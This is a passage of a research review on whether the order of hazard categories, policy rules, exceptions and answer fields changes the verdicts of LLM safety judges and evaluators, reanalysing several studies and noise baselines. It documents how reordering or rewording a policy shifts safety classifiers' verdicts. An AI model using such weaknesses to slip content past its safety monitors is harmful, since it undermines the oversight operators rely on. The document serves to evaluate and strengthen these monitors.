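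Padolsey also tested the order of criteria in a rubric. Clarity scores were about 3.5% lower when the model judged clarity last. On an average score of 4 out of 5, this would be about 0.14 points, which is smaller than the average gaps in the story and summary experiments. Padolsey calls this a recency bias, but the last criterion lost points instead of gaining them.

Wang and colleagues provide better evidence about boundaries. They merged categories on two five-point datasets and retested Qwen3-8B. The share of ratings that changed when the scale was reversed was 16.3 percentage points lower with three categories than with five, and 17.3 points lower with two. Merging "negative" with "very negative" removes a boundary where a model's rating could go either way. However, the two-category version also left out all the neutral texts, which were probably among the hardest to rate. Fewer categories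 don't always help, since most judges in the rubric experiments had more position bias with two score levels than with three.

In event coding, the models were much better at separating cooperation from conflict (average macro-F1 of 0.914 with the enriched codebook) than at choosing among the 15 detailed labels (0.633). Many of the label changes were therefore probably between neighbouring categories, but He and colleagues do not break them down this way. A stronger test would compare flip rates between texts that human coders agreed on and texts they disagreed on.

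Some boundary cases exist because the codebook leaves a question open. In the American protest data that Halterman and Keith used in *What is a protest anyway?*, a march that ends near its target could count as either a march or a protest. The human labels seem to give "march" priority, but the codebook doesn't clearly say so. They point out that human annotators would ask about an unclear category, while a model can accept it without comment. If the model's label then depends on which category comes first, the remedy is to add a priority rule, because neither order is wrong under the codebook as written.

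### What richer definitions fix

The enriched codebook contains many such rules, and it improved event coding. Average macro-F1 on the 15 labels was 0.457 with label names alone, 0.574 with short definitions and 0.633 with the enriched version.

The gain in stability was smaller. The share of labels that changed when the order was reversed fell from 25.5% to 21.2%. The enriched version added examples, boundary notes and rules together, so the experiment can't show which helped. In the test with only cooperation and conflict, the enriched codebook was slightly less stable than the compact one, with a κ of 0.737 against 0.755.

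Models may also rely on a category's name more than its definition. He and colleagues reassigned the 15 names to different definitions and asked the models to follow the new pairings. One model still chose CONSULT for a passage about Merkel meeting Erdogan for talks, although the matching definition now belonged to COOPERATE. Average F1, weighted by label frequency, was only 0.105 with the compact codebook and 0.081 with the enriched one. The prompts still used some of the original names elsewhere, which may explain part of this failure.

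Neutral names such as LABEL_1 are closer to the codes in a hazard taxonomy, though these taxonomies usually list a descriptive name beside each code. With neutral names, the enriched codebook again scored lower than the compact one (0.519 against 0.566).

Adding definitions also had mixed results in stance detection. Li and colleagues explained each label in the prompt to see whether this would improve scores when the wording was badly chosen. On one dataset, the worst score rose from 0.388 to 0.560 for Llama 3 but fell from 0.487 to 0.378 for Flan-T5-xl. They did not test whether the explanations reduced order effects.

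Halterman and Keith tested whether models follow the exceptions in a definition. They added a note that a category did not apply if the document discussed an elephant, and added a sentence about elephants to the documents. A model passed only if it gave the right label in all four combinations, with and without the note and with and without the sentence. Mistral 7B and Llama 8B did poorly. Applying the exceptions in a safety policy, such as permission to discuss legal gun ownership, requires the same ability, and a small model that ignores them will make mistakes whatever order the categories are in.

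## Does the order of hazards and rules change a safety verdict?

Rule order can change the verdicts of small safety judges. When researchers reordered the rules in a written policy, four such models changed their verdicts on 11% to 34% of texts, and random variation probably explains only part of this. There is less evidence on larger models, and it is less direct because the experiments changed a policy's wording along with its order.

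### Shuffling the list of rules

*LPG*, the source of the invariance requirement described earlier, also reports a shuffling test on four models. Two are versions of Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model. One answers directly and the other writes out its reasoning first. GuardReasoner-3B also reasons in writing, but its developers trained it for general moderation, not for following an operator's own rules. Only DynaGuard-8B was built to follow such rules, so it is the closest of the four to a judge that reads a custom hazard list.

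Li and colleagues gave the models 2,000 texts from GuardSet-X, a dataset in which a single rule decides whether each text is safe. The models judged every text with the policy's rules in their original order and again in other orders, including the reverse and a random one. Only the order of the rules changed. The table shows each model's accuracy and the share of verdicts that stayed the same.

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, other orders | Verdicts unchanged |
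|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |

DynaGuard-8B lost 7.4 points of accuracy when the rules were reordered. It was 4.4 points ahead of Qwen3-4B with reasoning in the original order, but 3.5 points behind in the other orders. The order of the rules in the test could therefore change which of the two a developer picks. GuardReasoner-3B gained 6.4 points, so the original order wasn't best for every judge.

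With only two possible verdicts, every change turns a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. Let r be the share of DynaGuard-8B's verdicts that went from right to wrong, and w the share that went from wrong to right. If the accuracy and consistency figures cover the same orders, then

r + w ≤ 13.3%  and  r − w = 7.4%

At least three-quarters of the changed verdicts were therefore new errors. By contrast, reordering the political event codebook changed about a fifth of the labels but corrected roughly as many as it made wrong.

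Li and colleagues also give a standard deviation for each consistency figure, ranging from 31 to 47 points. They take these large values as a sign that many verdicts flip arbitrarily. But the values match what the averages alone would produce. If each comparison scores 1 when the verdict stays the same and 0 when it changes, and p is the average score, then

standard deviation = √(p(1 − p))

For DynaGuard-8B this is √(0.8673 × 0.1327) = 0.339, which matches the 33.9 points the paper reports. The other three also match. The standard deviations therefore give no information beyond the averages and can't show whether the flips were arbitrary.

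Li and colleagues also do not break the results down by where the decisive rule stood, so the results show an order effect but no evidence that the judges favoured earlier rules (primacy) or later ones (recency). They counted only changes between safe and unsafe, so a judge that still called a text unsafe but cited a different rule would have passed.

### How much of the change is noise?

Li and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of zero but did not report a repeat-run baseline. For a similar check in their appendix, they turned on random sampling, ran several models 15 times on 100 of the GuardSet-X texts, and reported how much accuracy varied between runs.

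Accuracy can hide flips that cancel each other, but its variation still gives a rough estimate of how many there were. If the verdict on a text is right with probability q, that text adds q(1 − q) to the variance of the number of correct verdicts. Two runs disagree about it with probability 2q(1 − q). Over N texts that vary independently,

expected flip rate between two runs = 2 × SD² ÷ N

where SD is the standard deviation of the number of correct verdicts.

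Qwen3-4B had the same accuracy in all 15 runs, yet reordering the rules changed 20.4% of its verdicts. This is the experiment's clearest evidence of an order effect, because there was almost no noise that could explain the changes.

GuardReasoner-3B had a standard deviation of 2.27, which implies that about 10% of its verdicts would flip between two identical runs. Reordering changed 34.3% of its verdicts, so order probably had a large effect here too. The expected flip rate for Qwen3-4B with reasoning is also about 10%, but reordering changed only 10.9% of its verdicts. Noise could explain most or all of those changes, which would fit with its steady accuracy.

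These estimates are rough. Random sampling should cause more flips than a temperature of zero, and comparing several orders gives each verdict more than one chance to change. The appendix also omits DynaGuard-8B, but the estimate for the smaller DynaGuard-4B is only about 2%. It is also unclear why noise would turn so many right verdicts wrong and so few wrong verdicts right.

Li and colleagues suggest that deliberate reasoning makes a judge less sensitive to order. Results for the two versions of Qwen3-4B support this, but GuardReasoner-3B also reasons before answering and was the least consistent of the four.

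### Reading the list without following it

In another experiment, Li and colleagues deleted the rules that an unsafe text violated and kept the rest of the policy, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B switched to "safe" on 64% of these texts and its reasoning version on 82%, but DynaGuard-8B did so on only 36%.

Li and colleagues interpret both experiments as showing that judges do not base their verdicts on the specific rules they are given, but the two results differ more than this suggests. A judge that completely ignored the policy would fail the deletion test but pass the shuffling test, since the order of rules it never used could not affect it. DynaGuard-8B's verdicts change when the rules are rearranged, so it does use the list, but it doesn't tie each verdict closely to the rule that should decide it.

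The paper also concludes that DynaGuard's specialized training weakened its ability to reason about policies. Testing this would require a comparison with the model that DynaGuard-8B was trained from, which the paper does not include. On the shuffling test, DynaGuard-8B changed fewer of its verdicts than Qwen3-4B, although more of its changes were mistakes.

### Moving exceptions and safe conditions to the front

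Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) ran a different kind of test on larger and better-known models. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, they rewrote a safety policy in several ways and checked whether models acting as judges still gave the same verdicts. The judges read records of what software agents had done and decided whether the agents had violated any of six criteria, such as those against assisting with illegal activity or sharing user data without authorization.

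Two of the rewrites mainly change the order. One puts exceptions first. For example, a ban on sharing private information without authorization becomes a statement that sharing is acceptable with authorization, and then that sharing without it is a violation. The other describes safe behaviour before unsafe behaviour.

Three annotators compared each exception rewrite with the original on six points, including scope, exceptions and the default verdict when the facts are uncertain. The researchers used a rewrite only if all three agreed that none of these points had changed. They did not require this of the safe-first rewrite, because it can change which verdict the policy favours in a borderline case.

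Weng and colleagues also ran each original prompt three times to get a baseline flip rate, which they subtracted from the rate for each rewrite. The table gives the baseline and the additional flips caused by each rewrite, in percentage points. ATBench is another set of agent records, and the second policy is a differently structured set of safety rules.

| Judge | Baseline flip rate | Exceptions first, main test | Exceptions first, ATBench | Exceptions first, second policy | Safe behaviour first, main test |
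|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 2.7 | −0.5 | 6.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 6.4 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 9.1 | 4.1 | 7.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 6.6 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 9.7 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8 | not tested | not tested | 0.6 |

Moving the exceptions clearly affected three of the four smaller judges in the main test. The largest effect was 9.1 points, for DeepSeek-V3.2 (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 14.6). The effect depended a lot on the policy, although Weng and colleagues call exception placement a universal weakness. It was substantial for Claude Haiku 4.5 under the main policy but slight under the second, while GPT-5.4-mini showed the reverse. Changing sentence structure had a larger effect on Gemini 3 Flash, at 10.4 points.

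None of these rewrites only reorders a hazard list. Moving an exception also changed the sentence around it. In the example above, "must not" disappears and an implied exception becomes an explicit permission. The sentence-structure rewrites mix reordered clauses with switches between active and passive voice. Some of the extra flips may therefore come from wording.

One case suggests how putting an exception first could mislead a judge. An agent had republished copyrighted material from a public health website, and human labelers had marked the action as safe. With the original policy, DeepSeek-V3.2 also judged it safe in all three runs. When the exceptions came first, it judged the action unsafe because the agent had not verified its authorization, and cited a rule about private information that had little to do with a public website. Weng and colleagues think the judge focused on authorization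 because the policy now opened with it. But replacing words with synonyms changed the verdict in the same way, so the exception's position can't be the only explanation.

Putting safe behaviour first pushed three judges (GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) towards "safe" verdicts. GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdict about as often as it would have anyway, with a flip rate only 0.5 points above the baseline, but the changes now leaned towards "safe". The flip rate alone would not show this. Some of the lean may be legitimate, though, since the rewrite can alter how the policy treats borderline cases.

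### How large are these effects?

In tests by Weng and colleagues, judges responded far more to a meaningful change in a policy than to a meaningless one. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 70.5% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts and 32.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Moving the exceptions, which should have had no effect, caused 9.1 and 6.4 points of additional flips in the same two models. These results don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges react with comparable strength to both kinds of change.

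The larger model in the study, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no additional flips when the exceptions moved. The test used only 200 texts, so it could have missed a small effect. The researchers calculated that reliably detecting a 5-point effect takes about 185 texts.

The paper still rates GPT-5.6-sol as "fragile" because 31% of its flips occurred on clear-cut cases under rewrites that kept the policy's meaning. That share isn't evidence that the model is sensitive to these rewrites, since random flips could produce a higher one. In the test of smaller judges on 200 texts, two-thirds of the texts with ambiguity labels were clear-cut, and three of the five kinds of rewrite preserved the meaning. If GPT-5.6-sol saw the same mix, 40% of evenly spread random flips would fall into this group (2/3 × 3/5).

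Clear cases were almost as vulnerable as ambiguous ones, which Weng and colleagues defined as cases whose strict and lenient human labels differed. Averaged over the three meaning-preserving rewrites, the additional flips were 2.7 points on clear cases and 3.8 on ambiguous ones for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3 and 4.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 3.7 and 3.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

This seems to conflict with the multiple-choice experiments, where models mostly changed their answers when they were uncertain. But a case that people agree about can still be difficult for a model. The study also tested two of these three judges on only 50 ambiguous cases, so it could easily have missed a difference of a few points. A better test would record each judge's confidence before the policy changed.

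Rewording a judge's instructions can have a much larger effect than any of these rewrites. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote twelve versions of a judge prompt with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to judge six models' replies to 400 harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies it judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, so the prompts with the lowest and highest rates must have led to different verdicts on at least 24.2% of those replies.

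Some of the prompts differed in more than wording: some asked the judge to assess a reply claim by claim and others as a whole, and some cast the judge as an expert. Among prompts with the same method and role, the gap still reached 20.1 points. These gaps are for the most affected model. The average gap over the six models was 13.4 points for all twelve prompts and 10.8 for matched ones. Zhang did not rerun identical prompts, so noise may have contributed a little.

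Most of the variation came from copyright, where the share of replies judged harmful moved by 39.6 points. No other category moved by more than 5.4 points, and harassment did not move at all. Whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful is debatable, and a judge's verdict on such a question may depend on small differences in its instructions. If order works the same way, a test on clearly violent requests could find no effect even if order changed verdicts in disputed categories such as copyright or specialized advice. An order test should therefore report results for each hazard separately.

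The true shuffle in *LPG* changed 20.4% of Qwen3-4B's verdicts with almost no noise. That is similar to the largest gap between matched prompts in Zhang's experiment, but the judges, texts and measures all differ. Neither Li and colleagues nor Weng and colleagues shuffled a standard taxonomy such as the MLCommons hazards, on which Llama Guard 3's categories are based. Their results don't show how often a frontier model's verdict would change if Self-Harm moved from eleventh place to first.

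### The whole policy or one rule at a time

Rule order can't affect a judge that sees only one rule, so comparing it with a judge that reads the whole policy gives some idea of how much a list can interfere with verdicts. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *SafePyramid*, using 1,000 conversations and policies written to match them. The judges had to name every rule that a conversation violated.

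The easiest policies have an average of 16 independent rules, about as many entries as a typical hazard taxonomy. Harder policies add exceptions and conditions, and average 29 rules. The table shows how often each judge named exactly the right set of rules.

| Judge | Separate rules, whole policy | Separate rules, one at a time | With exceptions, whole policy | With exceptions, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
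| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 47.8% | 35.3% | 51.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 46.5% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 36.8% | 37.5% | 2.3% | 28.4% |

The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored about 8 points lower when it read the whole list of rules than when it read the rules separately, and the smaller one scored less than 1 point lower. GPT-5.5 did better with the whole list, so the gpt-oss-safeguard models' specialized training gave them no advantage in handling it.

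Results differ when rules depend on one another. Both gpt-oss-safeguard models almost never identified the right set of rules when given the whole policy, but did so in 28% to 42% of cases when they judged one rule at a time. The list can't explain the whole gap, because the one-at-a-time prompts also gathered the context relevant to each rule. With that context gathered, the models no longer had to find an exception among 29 entries and connect it to the rule it modified.

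Zhang and colleagues found that exceptions were also the main source of error for most models on these policies. A common mistake was to apply an exception because one phrase in the conversation resembled its condition, while missing other context that ruled it out. DeepSeek-V3.2 made a similar mistake in the copyright case by applying an authorization condition that did not fit. Moving an exception to the top of a policy might make such errors more likely, but this comparison did not test that, because it varied the number of rules a judge saw, not their order.

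OpenAI's own multi-policy evaluation of the gpt-oss-safeguard models doesn't settle the matter either, because it gives no results for different orders of the policies.

### Why developers shuffle categories in training

Some developers try to prevent order effects by varying the lists in a judge's training data. When Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard, they shuffled the category codes from one training example to the next and changed the correct answers to match. A text about illegal weapons might have the answer "O3" in one example and "O5" in another, depending on which code the prompt assigned to the weapons category.

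Without this step, a model could learn to connect certain texts with a fixed code and make little use of the list. The training data would have made this shortcut especially effective, because 3,915 of the 6,769 unsafe user messages that Inan and colleagues collected belonged to Criminal Planning. If that category had always had the same code, a model could have given that code for every unsafe message and been right 58% of the time. It would then make systematic errors for any operator who renumbered the list.

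The paper describes shuffling "category indices", but it is unclear whether the categories also changed places or only exchanged codes. If only the codes changed, a model could learn to look up the right code and still give more weight to the category at the top.

Inan and colleagues also removed categories from the prompt, to make the model judge only by the categories listed there. In some examples they dropped a random selection of categories that the text did not violate and kept the same answer. In others they dropped every category that the text did violate and changed the answer to "safe". An operator who runs a firearms forum, for instance, might remove the weapons category and would not want the model to keep enforcing it. Li and colleagues tested the same ability when they deleted the violated rule.

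Li and colleagues took the idea further when training their own guardrail, LPG-4B. They converted the hazard categories of five public datasets into short rules and gave each training example a new list of four to ten rules in random order. If the text was unsafe, the list always included the rule it violated. In 30% of cases, they added one or two rules from another dataset so that the model would see differently worded rules together. The model therefore almost never saw the same list twice and had little chance to learn to expect a rule in a particular position.

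It is less certain whether this made LPG-4B insensitive to order. Li and colleagues did not include it in their shuffling test, but they compared it with DynaGuard-4B on the original DynaBench, which averages 14 rules per text, and on an altered version. The altered version shuffles the rules for half of the texts. For 30% of the unsafe texts, it also removes the violated rules and changes the correct verdict to "safe".

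| Model | Accuracy, original DynaBench | Accuracy, altered DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| LPG-4B | 73.9% | 72.2% |
| DynaGuard-4B | 71.8% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.9% | 63.1% |

LPG-4B held up much better than DynaGuard-4B, but the altered version both shuffled and deleted rules, and the deletions may have caused most of DynaGuard's loss. The deletions probably also raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy, because it missed most violations in both versions and more of the texts were now safe. Testing shuffled lists alone would have isolated the effect of order.

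LPG-4B also differs from DynaGuard-4B in that it works through a few internal reasoning steps, which it never writes out as text, before giving its verdict. Li and colleagues trained a version without those steps on the same varied lists, and it reached 68.1% on the altered benchmark. That is still almost 9 points above DynaGuard-4B, so the training data probably explains much of LPG-4B's advantage. However, the random order of the lists was only one of several differences in that data.

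*SingGuard* describes a broader version of the same approach. Its training examples show the policy in full, in part, as a single rule, or with several rules merged into one, and their wording and numbering also vary. One stated purpose is to keep the model from relying on a fixed rule order.

Another part of SingGuard's training may work against this. To create examples of written reasoning, a larger model checked each text against the rules one by one, and the first rule that applied became the category in the answer. A message that threatens someone and reveals their address would be categorized as "violence" or "privacy" depending on which of those rules came first. The developers kept an example only if its category matched the label they already had, which would remove some of these cases. The remaining ones could still teach SingGuard to cite the first rule that applies.

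## Does the order in which the answer is written matter?

A judge can read hazards in one order and write its verdicts in another. For example, a prompt might list Threats before Privacy but ask for the Privacy verdict first. The order of the verdicts can have its own effect because a language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and everything the model has already written.

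### Earlier verdicts become part of the input

Let x stand for the prompt, and y₁, y₂ and y₃ for three verdicts in the order the judge writes them. The probability of the whole answer is

P(y₁, y₂, y₃ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂)

When a language model writes three verdicts in sequence, the first depends only on the prompt, while the third also depends on the first two. This dependence doesn't create an order effect by itself, because the chain rule of probability holds for any three events in any order. A judge with perfectly consistent beliefs would give each combination of verdicts the same probability whatever order it assessed the hazards in, but language models aren't guaranteed to be consistent in this way.

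Suppose a message mocks a colleague and mentions where they live, and a judge asked about each hazard separately would say "yes" to Threats 60% of the time, to Harassment 40% and to Privacy 35%. Suppose also that when the judge answers all three together, any earlier "yes" adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a later one.

| Hazard | Asked separately | Threats, Harassment, Privacy | Privacy, Harassment, Threats |
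|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 60% | 60% | 72% |
| Harassment | 40% | 52% | 47% |
| Privacy | 35% | 50% | 35% |
| At least one "yes" | 84% | 84% | 84% |

The judge cites Privacy far more often when it answers that question last, but the share of unsafe verdicts stays the same. This is because a text is safe only if all three answers are "no", and in this example a "no" doesn't influence later answers. If a run of "no" answers lowered the chance of a "yes" on the next question by 10 points, the unsafe share would be 79.0% in the first order and 77.3% in the second. Carry-over can therefore greatly change which hazards the judge cites while barely changing the overall verdict.

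At a temperature of zero, the judge always picks the likelier answer, which can make the difference larger. When it starts with Threats, the probabilities of "yes" are 60%, 60% and 55%, so it cites all three hazards. When it starts with Privacy, they are 35%, 40% and 60%, so it cites only Threats, which comes last.

All of this assumes that the model writes from left to right. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) examines diffusion language models, which can fill in parts of a text out of sequence, so the order on the page doesn't have to match the order of the reasoning.

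### What each format settles first

Llama Guard writes the overall verdict before the hazard codes, so it must list a hazard if it has written "unsafe" and can't list one if it has written "safe". The guard models that Ghosh and colleagues trained write JSON with a verdict on the user's message first, then one on the response, then the categories. An "unsafe" in the first field could make the model too likely to label a polite refusal unsafe as well.

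*YuFeng-XGuard* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail model from Alibaba that gives its decision even earlier. Its first token is a single category from a list that includes "Safe", and an optional explanation follows. An operator can stop generation after that token and use its probability as a confidence score, but the explanation comes too late to change the decision.

A judge that answers for each hazard in turn and then gives an overall verdict commits to an answer on one hazard before it answers anything else. The overall verdict can take all the answers into account, although software could also calculate it by checking for any "yes". This format makes the judge address every hazard, but it also creates the most opportunities for carry-over from one answer to the next.

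When the reasons come first, the judge settles on an interpretation before giving a verdict. In the written template behind LPG, the model analyses the user's intent, then the relevant rules, and then gives a verdict with the numbers of any violated rules. Li and colleagues put intent first because users often disguise harmful requests as role-play or hypothetical scenarios. However, a model that wrongly decides the user is writing a novel may base the rest of its analysis on that mistake.

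Human annotators have more freedom. Ghosh and colleagues instructed theirs that they could either decide at the start that a text was safe or reach that label by elimination.

### Scores before reasons

An early test of answer order swapped the order of two JSON fields, "score" and "reasons". Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, had four OpenAI models rate 25 sets of flawed dialogues from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems), ten times each. The table shows average scores for three of the models.

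| Model | Score only | Score, then reasons | Reasons, then score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 4.03 | 4.66 | 5.78 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 3.13 | 3.26 | 5.34 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 6.74 | 7.69 | 7.54 |

The first two models scored more harshly when they wrote their reasons first. For the older GPT-4 the difference was 2.08 points, although it gave similar reasons in both orders. The newer GPT-4's scores hardly changed.

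The middle column shows that asking for reasons also matters. The newer GPT-4's score rose by almost a point when the model had to give reasons afterwards, even though the score couldn't depend on reasons it had not yet written. The instruction to point out the issues may have been enough to make the model stricter. Swapping the fields also changes the prompt, which has to describe the format.

Chen and colleagues did not compare the scores with human ratings, so the harsher scores were not necessarily more accurate. The prompt also included special rules, one of which was to prioritize the number of issues over their impact. Without these rules, most scores fell and the formats differed less. Listing the issues first may have helped the models apply the rule about their number. *A Better LLM Evaluator for Text Generation* (Chu, Chen and Nakayama, 2024) reports the same finding, but the two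 papers share much of their text, so they aren't independent evidence.

### Do reasons first improve safety verdicts?

Lin and colleagues ran the same guardrail model in both orders. They tested one version after ordinary fine-tuning and another after additional reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct verdicts and categories. The table gives F1 scores for four of their eight groups of tests.

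| Texts judged | Fine-tuned, label first | Fine-tuned, explanation first | With reinforcement learning, label first | With reinforcement learning, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User messages | 78.5 | 78.4 | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| Model responses | 80.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 | 80.9 |
| User messages, multilingual | 76.3 | 74.2 | 76.5 | 79.3 |
| Model responses, multilingual | 78.5 | 76.4 | 78.2 | 78.6 |

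After fine-tuning, the label-first order did better in all eight groups, by an average of 1.4 points. After reinforcement learning, the explanation-first order did better in six of the eight, with an average lead of 0.5 points. Fine-tuning had trained the model to write the label first, so the best order depends partly on how the developers trained the model.

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained the same small Llama model with and without reasoning before the verdict. The average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. Leaving out the reasoning isn't quite the same as moving it after the verdict, but in both cases the model gives its verdict without any written reasoning to draw on.

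Na argues that the reasoning mostly justifies a decision the model has already made. When Na had the model generate its reasoning again, the majority verdict changed on only about 5% of texts. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal state gave the same average confidence that texts were harmful, about 0.67, near the start of the reasoning as at the verdict.

Neither result is conclusive. Reasoning that reached the same decisive point every time would also produce stable verdicts, and average confidence can stay at 0.67 while confidence rises for some texts and falls for others.

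*Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) found the opposite. Among guardrail models with the same base model and training data, those that reasoned before giving a verdict did better, especially on harder tests. In *LPG*, too, a model that wrote out its reasoning reached about 73.1% accuracy on the altered DynaBench, 5 points more than the version that gave its verdict immediately. DynaBench texts come with long lists of rules, whereas Na tested mostly general judgments of harm. Na expects reasoning to help when a policy requires several steps, which would explain much of the disagreement.

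Results outside safety research are also mixed. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that a prompt for structured reasoning lost its benefit when the output had to begin with the conclusion. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) tested models on questions about images and found that answer order mattered much more for LLaVA than for another model. Reasons-first output was also harder for software to read until fine-tuning made the format consistent. The operator of a safety judge would have to decide whether to block or allow a text when the software can't find a verdict.

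Having a model write its reasons before its answer doesn't remove the effect of prompt order. In the score-level experiment by Xu and colleagues, the judges wrote feedback before each score, and most still favoured score levels at certain positions in the prompt.

### Carry-over between criteria

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 score news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order, in a single answer. A summary can read smoothly (coherence) and still get the facts wrong (consistency), but GPT-4's scores for these two qualities had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts.

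Stureborg and colleagues attribute the high correlation to anchoring, in which an earlier number pulls a later judgment towards it. However, GPT-4 might confuse the two qualities even when it scores them in separate prompts. People show a similar tendency, called the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises their ratings of others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites the halo effect as a reason to judge criteria separately.

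In a second experiment, Stureborg and colleagues varied the position of coherence among the four scores. Agreement between GPT-3.5 Turbo and the human experts (Kendall's τ) was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 second, 0.359 third and 0.368 fourth. Agreement was somewhat lower in the later positions, but the decline was small and uneven.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) uses a stronger design. It gives the judge a random earlier score for the text, presented as a real one, and compares the judge's new score with the score it gives without seeing an earlier one. Because the earlier score is random, it can't reflect the quality of the text. A third condition mentions the revision but omits the score, which separates the effect of the number from the effect of the surrounding wording. The paper concludes that earlier scores compromise the independence of later ones. All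 the random scores were below 4 on a five-point scale, so the design does not test whether a very high score has a similar influence.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* compared verdicts on medical checklist items judged one at a time with verdicts on the same items judged together. Across the four models, between 11% and 27% of verdicts changed, compared with 2% or less when the models repeated the one-at-a-time judgments. But a model given ten items in one prompt both reads the other nine and writes verdicts on them, and either could have caused the changes.

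Judging criteria together can also help. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared scoring criteria together with scoring them in separate calls, using twelve judges and several criteria, including safety. When the judges had to explain their verdicts, separate calls lowered average macro-F1 by 3.0 points. Without explanations, the difference was 0.2 points. Earlier answers may sometimes give a judge useful context, so a verdict that changes because of them isn't always worse.

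### Two orders that moved together

When Xu and colleagues tested criteria order, moving a criterion in the list also changed where its score appeared in the answer. The heading above the criteria included the instruction to "evaluate in this order", so when coherence moved from first to last, the judge wrote its score after five others for a story or three for a summary.

The shifts Xu and colleagues found could therefore come from a criterion's place in the prompt or from earlier scores influencing later ones, although they attribute the shifts to the order of the criteria in the prompt.

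Some of the other experiments avoid this problem because the model gave only one answer, so it had no earlier answers to carry over. In event coding, the model chose a single label. When Li and colleagues shuffled the rules of a safety policy, the version of Qwen3-4B that answered directly gave one overall verdict. Some of those verdicts changed, which is evidence that prompt order can matter even when one hazard verdict can't influence the next.

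### An experiment that would separate them

A tester could vary the two orders independently, giving four versions of the prompt. The invented figures below show how often a judge answers "yes" for Threats, which is the first hazard in the usual order and the last in the reverse order.

| | Answer in usual order | Answer in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in usual order | 20% | 30% |
| Prompt in reverse order | 14% | 24% |

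Each effect is the average of two comparisons:

prompt effect = ½ × [(14 − 20) + (24 − 30)] = −6 points

answer effect = ½ × [(30 − 20) + (24 − 14)] = +10 points

An experiment that reversed both orders at once would measure only the 4-point difference between 20% and 24%, which is the sum of the two effects. If the effects had been −10 and +10 points, the measured difference would have been zero.

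In this example, reversing the order of the answer adds 10 points whichever order the prompt uses. Real results might differ between the two rows, for instance because a judge makes more mistakes when the prompt and answer are in different orders, so the tester should report all four figures.

Answer order is hard to test on its own because the instructions for the answer usually contain a second list of hazards. Reversing the JSON fields in those instructions also changes the prompt, as it did in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. With an open model, the tester can leave that list out, write each hazard's name into the answer and have the model fill in only "yes" or "no". The tester can use the same method to test carry-over directly, by filling in the first verdict at random and checking whether the second one changes.

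A model that reasons before answering may work through the hazards in the order of the prompt even when the fields in its final answer are in the reverse order, so the tester should also record the order in which the hazards appear in the reasoning.

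## How can an order effect be told apart from noise?

To measure an order effect, a tester who reorders a hazard list also needs a repeat-run baseline, which is the rate at which verdicts change when the identical prompt is run again. Many judges change some verdicts even then. If 8% of verdicts change after reordering, some of those changes may be noise, and the most common error in such tests is to report the full 8% as an order effect.

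### Why identical prompts give different verdicts

Even at a temperature of zero, a judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different sequence can give a slightly different total. When "safe" and "unsafe" are almost equally probable, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model writes.

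The sequence of additions depends on how many requests the server processes together. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports that researchers at Thinking Machines Lab argue each calculation is often perfectly repeatable for a given batch of requests, but the batch varies with other people's traffic.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this variation is negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and substantial between about 0.2 and 0.8. Noise therefore mostly affects borderline texts. Reordering probably affects the same texts most, so a tester can't tell an order effect from noise by looking at which verdicts changed.

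Noise differs greatly between judges. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four models compare each pair of answers ten times at temperature zero. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 0.13% of comparisons and two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 4.9%. Gemini's disagreements came from a minority of comparisons, on which any two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

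A baseline from one task doesn't carry over to another. In a pilot with 80 prompts and a different pair of answers, Claude Haiku's rate was 2.9%.

### The excess flip rate

The correction is a subtraction:

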